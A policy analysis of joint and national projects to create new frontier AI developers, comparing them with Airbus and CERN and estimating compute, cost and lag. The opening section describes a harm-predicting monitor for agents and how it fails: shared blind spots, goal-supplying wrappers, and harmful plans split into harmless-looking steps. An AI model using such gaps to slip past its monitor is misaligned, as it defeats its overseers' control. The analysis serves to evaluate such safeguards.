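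As a guardrail, the predictor would work alongside an agent from another developer. If the agent proposed to delete a set of files, for example, the predictor would only estimate the probability of serious harm. Ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit set by people.

This check is more valuable the less its errors overlap with the agent developer's own. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions and its developer's safeguards catch 900. A second monitor that has unrelated blind spots and misses one harmful action in ten would let through about 10 of the remaining 100. A monitor trained with data and rewards similar to the developer's might miss 80. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why adding another chatbot developer improves safety less than its separate weights suggest. The counting rule treats a ninth chatbot and a frontier-level Scientist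 AI as one new lineage each, although the Scientist AI would be more independent.

A different aim does not guarantee this independence, especially if LawZero starts from another developer's base model. Even a model trained from scratch would learn from much the same text as competing models. What people write is often untrue, so a model that predicts this text well may repeat common errors with great confidence. LawZero can test predictions against known outcomes in many areas, but few outcomes are known for the rare disasters that matter most.

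Someone could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Software could do this automatically. The model's lack of goals would then offer little protection, because the user or the software would supply them. This is a strong argument for controlling access to the most capable versions, even though open publication would help outside researchers check them.

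Finally, a monitor much weaker than the agent it checks could miss the harmful purpose of a long series of harmless-looking steps. It need not match a frontier agent in every skill, since judging a plan is often easier than devising one. But LawZero would still have to keep its predictor fairly close to the frontier, on a budget far smaller than those of the companies whose models it checks. It is not yet known whether its method works at that scale.

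If LawZero trained a general-purpose base model at the frontier, it would raise the number of lineages from eight to nine. It could also be useful without training one. In the earlier illustration, eight developers with a 5% risk each had a 34% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a good monitor cut each developer's risk to 4%, the total would fall to 28%. That is a drop of about six percentage points, compared with a rise of about three from adding a ninth developer.

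### National programmes that continue

The founders of EFAI intend it to add to existing European work rather than replace it. In its announcement, the Élysée calls for Europe to keep supporting its existing companies and start-ups while launching the new laboratory. The Polish digital ministry runs its work on EFAI alongside its own programme of Polish language models. Mistral is expanding too. According to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, it committed to developing computing capacity with ASML as part of a pact of eight European companies, which Euronews covered in *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

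Canada has a similar mix of projects. Its government backs LawZero and has been discussing funding for Cohere, which is merging with the German company Aleph Alpha. The merger may reduce two lines of models to one, but neither company was at the frontier, and LawZero did not cause the merger.

Germany is the clearest case of a state that supports both joint and national projects. In May 2026 it launched Next Frontier AI, a €125 million programme, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). The programme is open to teams from across Europe, but SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, runs it. Jano Costard, who leads SPRIND's competitions, argues that global competition moves too fast to wait for other players to enter the market.

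SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* explains the rules. Up to ten teams start, each can receive as much as €25 million in stages, and SPRIND drops some of them after every round. The budget would cover the full amount for only five teams, so several must leave early. After two years up to three teams will remain, and SPRIND will help each raise as much as €1 billion for a frontier laboratory. If all three reached the frontier, the number of lineages would rise from eight to eleven, and this national programme would have added more than EUROPA, EFAI or LawZero would alone.

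Governments can afford this variety while each project is fairly small. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, so if one costs €100 million today, its equivalent in two years would cost about €1.2 billion. Germany might then have to choose between EFAI, LawZero and its own laboratories, much as Britain had to choose between CERN and its national accelerators.

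## Pooling companies on the model of Airbus

European governments faced a similar choice over airliners in the 1960s. Britain and France were each paying for national designs that sold far worse than Boeing's, and the next generation would cost much more. Together with West Germany and Spain, they eventually backed a single manufacturer, Airbus. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents. Airbus is closer to AI in one respect, because its partners were companies with their own products to give up.

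### From a partnership to one company

In 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop the A300, a wide-body airliner for short and medium routes. The British government withdrew in April 1969, partly because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor and funded its work with its own money and a West German loan. In December 1970 the French company Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, a group of German manufacturers, founded Airbus Industrie. Spain's CASA joined in 1971, and Britain returned in 1979 through the state-owned British Aerospace.

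| Share of Airbus Industrie | 1970 | 1971 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aérospatiale, France | 50% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Deutsche Airbus, West Germany | 50% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| CASA, Spain | – | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| British Aerospace, Britain | – | – | 20% |

Airbus Industrie coordinated the design and sold the aircraft, while the partners built them in their own factories. France took the avionics and final assembly, Germany most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain parts of the tail.

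Governments paid for much of the development of Airbus aircraft through launch aid. A state lent its national company the money to develop that company's part of an aircraft, and the company repaid the loan from a levy on each one sold. If the aircraft failed, the state lost the money. In 1984, Britain lent British Aerospace £250 million for its share of the A320. This support mattered most in the mid-1970s, when Airbus went more than a year without selling an aircraft. A private company with so few orders might well have closed the programme.

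The partnership had an obvious flaw in that each partner was both an owner and a supplier. A partner could gain by charging Airbus more for its parts, and it kept its real costs secret. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a single group, EADS. The next year EADS and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, put their Airbus factories and staff into one company, 80% owned by EADS. This full merger came about 30 years after the partnership began.

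### What happened to the national airliners

By then the partners' earlier jet airliners had long since gone out of production.

| Airliner | Country | End of production | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravelle | France | Early 1970s | 282 |
| Mercure | France | 1975 | 12 |
| VFW 614 | West Germany | Late 1970s | 19 |
| Trident | Britain | 1978 | 117 |
| One-Eleven | Britain | 1980s | About 240 |

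Boeing built 1,832 of its 727, which competed with the Trident. Most of the European aircraft went out of production because of age or weak sales, and would have done so even without Airbus. Airbus instead replaced the aircraft that would have succeeded them. For example, the British Aircraft Corporation wanted to build the Three-Eleven, a wide-body that would have competed directly with the A300. The British government refused to fund it in December 1970, just as France and Germany were founding Airbus Industrie. It also declined to rejoin Airbus then, so it was probably trying to save money more than to make room for a European aircraft.

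The absorption covered only large airliners. British Aerospace went on building a small regional jet, the 146, and its successors until the early 2000s.

None of the national manufacturers had built a wide-body. Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed all had one flying by the end of 1970, so the A300 raised the number of Western wide-body makers from three to four. The number fell to two after Lockheed left the market in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Competition from Airbus contributed to both exits, although Lockheed's airliner was in trouble before the A300 sold well. Under the counting rule, Airbus combined several developers behind the frontier and at first raised the number at the frontier by one.

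### Eurofighter and Rafale

In 1983 the governments of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain also began planning a common fighter aircraft for the 1990s. France wanted a fairly light aircraft that could also fly from its carriers, with the French company Dassault leading the design. Britain and West Germany wanted a heavier aircraft built mainly for air combat and would not accept French leadership. France left the project in the summer of 1985.

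Dassault already had a demonstrator under construction, and it flew in July 1986. The French state paid for the aircraft that followed, the Rafale. The other countries built the Eurofighter Typhoon and divided the work according to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. Britain and Germany took 33% each, Italy 21% and Spain 13%. A Typhoon prototype flew in 1994, and both fighters entered service in the early 2000s. Sweden, which had never joined the talks, built a third fighter, the Gripen.

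Pooling reduced the number of fighters, since Britain and Germany had each been studying their own design, but it left two aircraft where the governments had wanted one. Spain hesitated when France left, then joined the other three a few weeks later. It had no company that could design a modern fighter alone, so staying out would have left it without a fighter of its own.

### When partners give up their own programmes

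A partner is most likely to give up its own programme when the next product costs more than it can comfortably raise and the joint programme gives it a worthwhile share of the work. Both conditions held for fighters in 1985, but France still left the joint project because it had a company able to design a whole aircraft and a government willing to buy it. A joint programme can therefore replace its partners' own programmes only if no important partner can also go on alone. The Airbus partners came close to meeting this condition in large airliners. Aérospatiale had the skill to lead a design, but neither it nor the French state wanted to bear the cost and risk alone.

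Dividing the work also makes a merger hard to undo. Britain still makes wings for Airbus, but no British company now designs and assembles complete large airliners. The British scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, came home knowing enough to build a bomb.

A training run is harder to divide than an aircraft. One country can build the wings while another builds the fuselage, but pre-training is a single process, and the team that runs it learns most of what is needed to repeat it. The other partners could collect data, test the model or tune it. After a few generations of models, they would probably lose the ability to train a base model themselves, as Britain lost the ability to build a whole airliner. A company that still hopes to reach the frontier has good reason to refuse a supporting role.

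### The Airbus for AI proposal

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" that would build frontier models and sell access to them. Public AI presented the plan in September 2025 in *An Airbus for AI*, describing it as an international laboratory "for the rest of the world" and saying that a team was working with partners on the first steps.

The suggested members are Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France and Britain, with room for others. Each would nominate at least one organisation, which could be a company such as Mistral or Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a regional group. Tan and colleagues would start with at most four laboratories and think two would be enough.

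The shared company would pre-train the models, pool computing power and experts, and sell under one brand through one interface. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these organisations to national airlines. Just as Iberia flies aircraft it did not build, a Spanish AI company would own and operate a version of the shared model.

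In the first step, a team of ten would spend three months building a product on existing open models, using about 100,000 GPU-hours costing some $150,000. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, those GPU-hours would provide about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of Scher and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Tan and colleagues accept that this would not produce a frontier model. They want to find customers first and train a large model later.

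The proposal gives no total budget. Governments could buy shares in the company, promise to use its models in public services, or give it public data and computing time. A member could also run its national organisation as a public utility, which would earn a regulated return on its computers as a water company does on its pipes. Computers don't last for decades as pipes do, so the regulator would have to let an AI utility recover its costs in two or three years.

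Tan and colleagues do not say outright whether members would give up their national models. They aim to "unify" existing national efforts, and the shared company would do the pre-training, which suggests that separate national base models would end. But the national organisations would keep their own tuned versions, and Tan and colleagues leave open how closely the laboratories would merge, mentioning a full merger, a cooperative and a looser federation. In a federation, Mistral could contribute staff to the shared model and continue to train its own.

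If Mistral, Cohere and several public laboratories merged their pre-training, no frontier lineage would end, as with the middle-power consortium. If their shared model reached the frontier, it would add a ninth lineage, much as the A300 added a competitor to the market for wide-body aircraft.

Tan and colleagues thought the time was right partly because most private companies were giving up pre-training and speculative money for it was beginning to dry up. This has not proved true. Mistral has since raised billions of euros, and Cohere is trying to do much the same. Money does not guarantee success, but companies that can raise so much need a merger less than the Airbus partners did.

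The two industries also have different kinds of customers, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Airbus sold to a few airlines, many owned by the states that financed it, so governments could help secure its first orders. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and businesses, who can change supplier much more easily than an airline can replace its fleet. In 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. Governments could guarantee some demand through public services, but a frontier developer would need far more.

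The proposal's safeguards also depart from the Airbus precedent. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas for work and want clear milestones, with a plan to close the company if it misses them. These are sensible ways to avoid waste, but guaranteed work was a large part of why governments stayed in Airbus, and strict sales milestones might have led to its closure in 1976.

### Training one model across many sites

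Project Tapestry would pool laboratories without first merging them. It belongs to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, with Yann LeCun as its chief science advisor. About 30 people met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). They included developers of the Swiss open model Apertus, India's publicly funded BharatGen programme, and AI Singapore's models.

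*Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance's account of the first results, lists BharatGen and Monash University in Australia among the consortium's members. It does not list Apertus or AI Singapore, although both attended a workshop. India has made the firmest promise. The AI Alliance reports that BharatGen will anchor the project and help lead its work on distributed training. Tapestry is not a joint project in the strict sense, because the AI Alliance, not a group of states, runs it.

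Every site starts with the same base model and trains it further on its own data. It then sends back the changes to the model's weights, while the data stay where they are. A central team checks and combines the changes, sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version the new weights are a weighted average:

θ_new = θ + w₁(θ₁ − θ) + w₂(θ₂ − θ) + …

Here θ stands for the shared weights, θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights after training at the first and second site, and the factors w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 at an Indian site and to 0.54 at an Australian one. If the Indian site trained on twice as much data, its change counts double and the new value is 0.58.

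The main difficulty is deciding how often to merge the sites' weights. Chips in one data centre combine their results at every training step, which would be far too slow over ordinary long-distance links. For illustration, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, and sending it one way over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange weights after each one, the chips are idle 94% of the time. If they exchange weights every 500 steps, the chips are idle only 3% of the time. But the sites' models diverge between exchanges, and the average of two good models may be worse than either.

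The Alliance's first experiments ran into this problem. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models and exchanged only weights. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site also had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. However, a site that lost its connection could keep training alone. The Alliance says that earlier researchers have trained models across distant data centres and matched the results of ordinary training. Its own results suggest that this will be harder for a typical group of middle powers because their equipment differs so much.

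The Alliance also tested whether local data would give a model local values. Further training on culturally specific text changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. To its credit, the Alliance published this result along with its successes. If one base model is adapted to many countries, the national versions may therefore describe their values differently but behave much alike.

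Keeping the data at each site also makes a model harder to inspect. If one site's data contained planted text, the others would see only changes to the weights. At the Paris workshop, Dean Wampler of IBM proposed a full record of contributions and a way to remove any one of them later. That would help, but a change is probably hard to remove cleanly after other sites have trained on top of it.

Distributed training could also weaken a compute cap such as MAGIC's, which depends on large sites being hard to hide. If many small sites could train a frontier model together, inspectors would have to watch all of them and the traffic between them. Tapestry is an open project and doesn't pose this threat itself, but others could copy its methods.

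A single Tapestry base model would be one lineage, however many countries tuned it. (In "N+1", the Alliance's name for its design, N is the number of national or institutional versions, not of frontier developers.) The workshop did not settle which model to start from. If the project started from another developer's open weights, its model would at first belong to that developer's lineage. The current plan is to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and to attempt a frontier-scale one from the summer of 2027 if the partners can find enough computing power, data and money. The plan does not require Apertus or BharatGen to stop training its own models, and the number of frontier lineages stays at eight until the larger effort succeeds.

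### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The clearest case of an actual merger is between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The two companies announced it in April 2026 with the support of both governments, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The plan valued the combined company at about $20 billion.

Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha looks more like a purchase than a merger of equals. The combined company will keep Cohere's name, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026), and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, remains in charge. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive will become chief operating officer, and one of its founders will lead research. Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts show less than €1 million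 in revenue for 2023.

As with Airbus, each country keeps a visible share. Cohere (2026) promises headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, a research centre at Aleph Alpha's current office in Heidelberg, and senior posts and research in both countries. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and will supply computing capacity through its cloud business. It is also building a data-centre campus in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips.

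Cohere trains the Command family of models, which customers can run on their own computers. Aleph Alpha trained the Luminous models and later the smaller Pharia models, and for a time many people in Germany saw the company as the country's answer to OpenAI. Before the merger, Aleph Alpha had stepped back from frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. Its most recent work was on specialised language models for governments and regulated industries.

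The merger combines two developers behind the frontier, one of which had already stopped trying to reach it, so it does not end any line of frontier models. This also helps explain why the merger was possible. Aleph Alpha had no realistic way of building a frontier model alone, which put it in Spain's position in 1985 rather than France's.

The merger may still affect the number of frontier developers. In October, Cohere (2026) announced a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, partly to pay for computers to train "frontier‑level enterprise models". If Cohere succeeds, the number of frontier lineages will rise from eight to nine. Digital Magazin's *Cohere* (2026) points out that 7 billion is a target and that only a first closing was certain at the time. Two weeks later, BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reported that Cohere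 had secured most of the money and that the merger was in the final stages of completion, so the two companies had not yet legally become one by mid-November.

Canada's government is one of the new investors in the round. Mondaq describes the merger as part of a strategy in which Canada and Germany pool resources to compete. But the German government is not among the investors that Cohere named, and the two states have announced no joint oversight of the company, which remains private with political support. Unlike the governments behind Airbus, Canada and Germany encouraged a merger but left most of the financing to banks and a supermarket owner.

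### The commitment of eight European companies

On 2 December 2026, the day seven states launched EFAI, eight large European companies met at the Élysée Palace and promised to work together on AI. They were Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had started the initiative.

The commitment consists of separate projects. Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity to support advanced AI models and strengthen critical infrastructure. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Airbus will work with Mistral, using AI to design, certify and build lower-emission aircraft, and BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles, HotNews.ro reports. The French presidency says the projects could add up to €150 billion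 a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035. This is a political estimate that assumes everything goes well, and it gives little indication of how much the companies will spend.

The computing plan matters most for the number of frontier developers. ASML has been a major shareholder in Mistral since 2025, so they already share an interest. More computers would make it easier for Mistral to train a larger base model. If that model reached the frontier, the number of lineages would rise by one, because ASML has no general-purpose models to give up. Neither company has announced the size, budget or opening date of the new capacity.

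The eight companies remain separate, with their own shareholders and products. Mistral is the only one known mainly for training general-purpose models, and the pact makes the others its partners and customers. The pact does not create a joint company or a shared base model, and no company promises in it to stop a competing project. The European Commission is preparing a technology sovereignty fund, which is closer to launch aid and could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. If the fund held shares in several of them, it could encourage a merger, but it could just as easily keep weak competitors in business.

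## Whether a joint project could reach the frontier and stay there

A joint project that hires or absorbs a leading American company starts at the frontier. The other projects discussed so far, including the consortium of middle powers, EFAI and the pooled companies, would have to catch up, and each would add a frontier lineage only once it did. Their chances depend on compute, money and time, and on how much a latecomer can save by learning from the leaders.

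### From processors to training runs

Governments announce their plans in processors, GPU-hours or parameters, so comparing them first requires converting these figures into FLOP. The conversions below again use a rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for an Nvidia H100, about 40% of its peak. Newer chips do several times more, and the estimates count each Nvidia Blackwell chip as two and a half H100s.

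The states behind EFAI may provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. At the assumed speed, this comes to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be a lot by European standards, since OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project that builds open language models, received just over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. But EFAI's hours would have to cover all the laboratory's experiments as well as its largest run.

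A gigafactory with 100,000 processors could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if it used all of them for one training run, which would leave no capacity for other customers.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, if it had 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. That is a quarter of EFAI's planned yearly supply. EUROPA's model might use only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, in which case it would need a tenth as much.

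Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026 this was still the largest training run Epoch knew of. The leading developers have probably done larger ones since, but they publish too little for a reliable estimate. If the earlier trend of fivefold growth a year continued, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The table assumes a run of 90 days on all of a project's processors.

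| Project | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, planned public computing time | 11,400 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.07 times |
| Domyn's own cluster, for EUROPA | 14,400 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 0.09 times |
| One large gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 times |
| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | 1 million | 3.1 × 10^27 | 6 times |
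| Leicht's middle-power consortium | 7.5 million | 2.3 × 10^28 | 47 times |

The three projects that governments already back could not repeat even a leading training run from 2025 in this time, and the two other projects that could exceed it are still only plans.

The figure for a gigafactory may be too low. Data Center Dynamics reports that the original plan of February 2025 was for around 100,000 latest-generation chips at each site. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the German research ministry still described the sites as having more than 100,000 AI processors. If those were Blackwell chips, a 90-day training run would reach 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than was used to train Grok 4. But the tender requires only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and a builder has little reason to buy more than it can rent out.

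Some bidders have larger plans. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d'IA* reports that a French consortium including Orange and Iliad wants a gigawatt of capacity, more than six times the minimum for a large site, for about €10 billion. The consortium would spread this capacity over several data centres around France. A Nordic and Baltic group led by Telia and Nokia would divide its site among four countries, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Neither arrangement is well suited to a single large training run.

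### What the leaders spend

In April 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $725 billion combined that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By November, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, put the expected total at up to $740 billion, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put it at close to $750 billion.

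The gigafactory programme is still worth €30 billion in public and private money. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $35 billion, or what the four companies spent every 15 days between July and September. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* put the difference at a factor of 20, but compared the whole European programme with a single year of American spending. If the builders spread their investment over five years, the yearly difference is about a factor of 100. The European total is also less certain because, as LeMagIT points out, each state decides how much computing time to order and when, so nobody knows whether the states' half of the public money will reach €5 billion.

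This comparison is unfair to Europe in one way, because much of the American capacity serves cloud customers rather than frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A joint project with enough money could therefore rent capacity instead of waiting years to build its own data centers.

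But single developers are also spending amounts that few joint projects could match. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has budgeted $88.1 billion to invest in 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Of the joint projects, only Leicht's consortium, at about $125 billion a year, comes close. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, and EFAI's private partners have promised €160 million a year. The EU also wants a €50 billion fund for critical technologies, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). The fund would buy stakes in AI, quantum and other companies, so a frontier laboratory could expect only part of the money.

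### The cost of delay

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute grows by 14% a month. It would grow by 24% in the seven weeks that EuroHPC added to the deadline for large gigafactories.

Joint projects are prone to such delays because several treasuries have to agree. A large number of bidders can add to the delays. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), the Commission had expected four or five proposals in 2025 and received 77, for 60 locations. This interest is good for the programme, but turning 77 proposals into a few consortia takes time.

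A treaty takes longer still. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in December 1949, UNESCO took up the idea in June 1950, and the treaty that created CERN came into force on 29 September 1954. The process took four and a quarter to four and three-quarter years, depending on the starting point. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year for four and a half years, it would increase about 1,400 times. At fourfold or sixfold a year, it would increase about 500 or 3,200 times. A consortium that had budgeted for a leading training run at the start would have a tiny fraction of what it needed by the time its treaty was in force.

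An EU joint undertaking would avoid most of this. EuroHPC began work ten months after it was proposed, and at the same rate, frontier compute would rise a little less than fourfold in that time. Delay also has a small advantage, since a project that buys its chips later gets more computing for its money. This offsets only part of the loss, because the leaders also buy better chips and spend more each year.

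Fivefold growth may not last, however. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers cannot keep extending their runs, because beyond a certain length they would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks growth could therefore slow after 2027, unless developers compensate by using more chips. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would become roughly threefold, and the increase over four and a half years would be about 140 times instead of 1,400.

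Money is another limit. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the start of 2029 would use 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, and completing it in 90 days would take 45 million H100 equivalents. The Centre for Future Generations' budget allows about €24,500 for each H100 equivalent, including buildings and networks. At that price, the computers would cost €1.1 trillion. Chips will be cheaper by then, but probably not by enough to make such a run affordable.

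Investors are already uneasy. After the four companies reported their results for the third quarter of 2026, their combined market value fell by about $900 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had negative cash flow of about $45 billion for the quarter, according to Finance.ua, and Alphabet and Meta are raising new money to keep building. But Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard. The spending may therefore slow without collapsing. That would be the best realistic outcome for a joint project, because it would have more time to catch up while chips and expertise remained easy to find.

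### How much better methods could save

A latecomer also benefits from progress in algorithms and data, which steadily reduces the compute needed for any given level of ability. Suppose the leaders' compute grows by a factor g each year and the compute needed to match a fixed level falls by a factor e. A leading model from L years ago used g^L times less compute than today's, and matching it now takes e^L times less again. If the leaders have R times as much compute as the project, it trails them by

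L = ln R / ln(g × e) years.

The next table applies this to the start of 2029, assuming fivefold growth from Grok 4 and the 90-day runs above. It uses two illustrative values for how fast methods improve, because that rate is uncertain.

| Project | Lag if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Lag if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| One large gigafactory | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
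| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Leicht's consortium | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |

If the leaders' compute grew only threefold a year, Leicht's consortium would be level with them at the start of 2029. A gigafactory would still be about two years behind. Its gap in compute would be smaller, but the leaders' earlier models would also be closer in compute to their newest ones.

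The formula assumes everyone has equally good methods. The leaders keep their best methods secret, which would lengthen the lag. But a follower can copy what others publish, and this seems to matter more. The best Chinese open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index in September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, uses 42 billion parameters at a time. If its pre-training used 15 trillion tokens, it took less than 1% of Grok 4's compute. The formula would put it well over a year behind the leaders, yet Leicht estimated in June that the best open models trailed by only about four months.

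That estimate may be too generous. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models three to six points behind the leading closed ones on the company's index. By late September, the gap was 12 points on a newer version of the index. The company changed its tests again on 27 October, and 60% of them are now private or have secret answers. The gap on this version is 26 points, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points.

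Le Fil IA's article is an AI-written summary of a report by another French site, and no person checked it before publication, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are right, there are at least two possible explanations. The open models may have done well on the old tests partly because their developers trained them for those tests, or the new tests may contain harder tasks, at which weaker models fail more often. In both cases, the open models are further behind on unfamiliar work than their earlier scores suggested.

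### Mistral's distance from the leaders

Mistral Large 4 gives some idea of what a European company can achieve alone. Its October preview scored 38 on the older version of the index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher. Mistral published the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of training, which improved its results in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On the current index, the finished model scores 26 and the preview 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Both are less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's 58, though index points are not a precise measure of ability.

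Mistral's Large 4 scored 82% on a test of complete cybersecurity tasks, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model. The leading American models scored close to zero because they declined some of the tasks, so the result doesn't show that Mistral is ahead of them in cybersecurity.

A shortage of compute probably explains part of the gap with the frontier. Mistral (2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4's training, and using three times as much text would raise the share to only 3%. A joint project with a gigafactory could use far more compute.

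Compute can't be the only explanation, though. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much smaller Chinese model with 18 billion active parameters, scored four points more than Large 4 on the older index. If both were trained on the same amount of text, it would have needed about a third of Large 4's compute. Its developer, Z.ai, may have had better methods, better data or more help from the outputs of stronger models. A joint project would need at least better methods and better data, and it couldn't get them by merging its members' supercomputers.

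### The catch in using open weights

The cheapest way for a joint project to catch up would be to start from someone else's model. For example, it could take MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored eight points higher than Large 4 on the older index, and train it on another trillion tokens of European text. That would require about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 175,000 GPU-hours, which EFAI's planned processors could complete in 15 hours.

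Public services might get a good model this way, but it would be derived from a Xiaomi model, and its next generation would depend on Xiaomi publishing another. Chinese developers do not always publish their new models. Le Fil IA notes that Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3 but not those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The money saved also makes it harder to become independent later. A project's own first base model would probably be worse than the newest free one, as Mistral's is. Ministers would then have to justify paying hundreds of millions of euros for an inferior model by pointing to benefits that are hard to see, such as different blind spots and protection against a future cut-off. A sensible compromise would be to use open weights for public services from the start and reserve most of the computing power for a separate base model. This would help with safety only if the project didn't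 also use the open model to produce its training data.

### Researchers and pay

Research staff cost less than chips, but public bodies find them harder to get. The pilot phase of RAISE includes €75 million to train new AI researchers, according to *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025). At the average pay in the Centre for Future Generations' budget, the same sum would employ 150 people for one year. Training programmes are useful in the long run, but a laboratory trying to reach the frontier within two or three years needs people who have already trained very large models. Most of them work for the companies it would be trying to match. EFAI might attract some with unusual research and the freedom to publish, which is another reason for it to avoid copying the leaders' products.

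### Paying for the next model

A project that reached the frontier would soon have to pay for another model to stay there. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year. A group of states could easily afford this sum, although it excludes failed experiments, staff and many of a developer's other costs.

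The yearly increase in training costs is harder for governments to handle than the cost itself. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and the next one begins in 2028. If training costs kept doubling every year, a fixed annual allocation that paid for one leading training run in 2028 would cover half of a run in 2029 and one sixty-fourth of a run in 2034.

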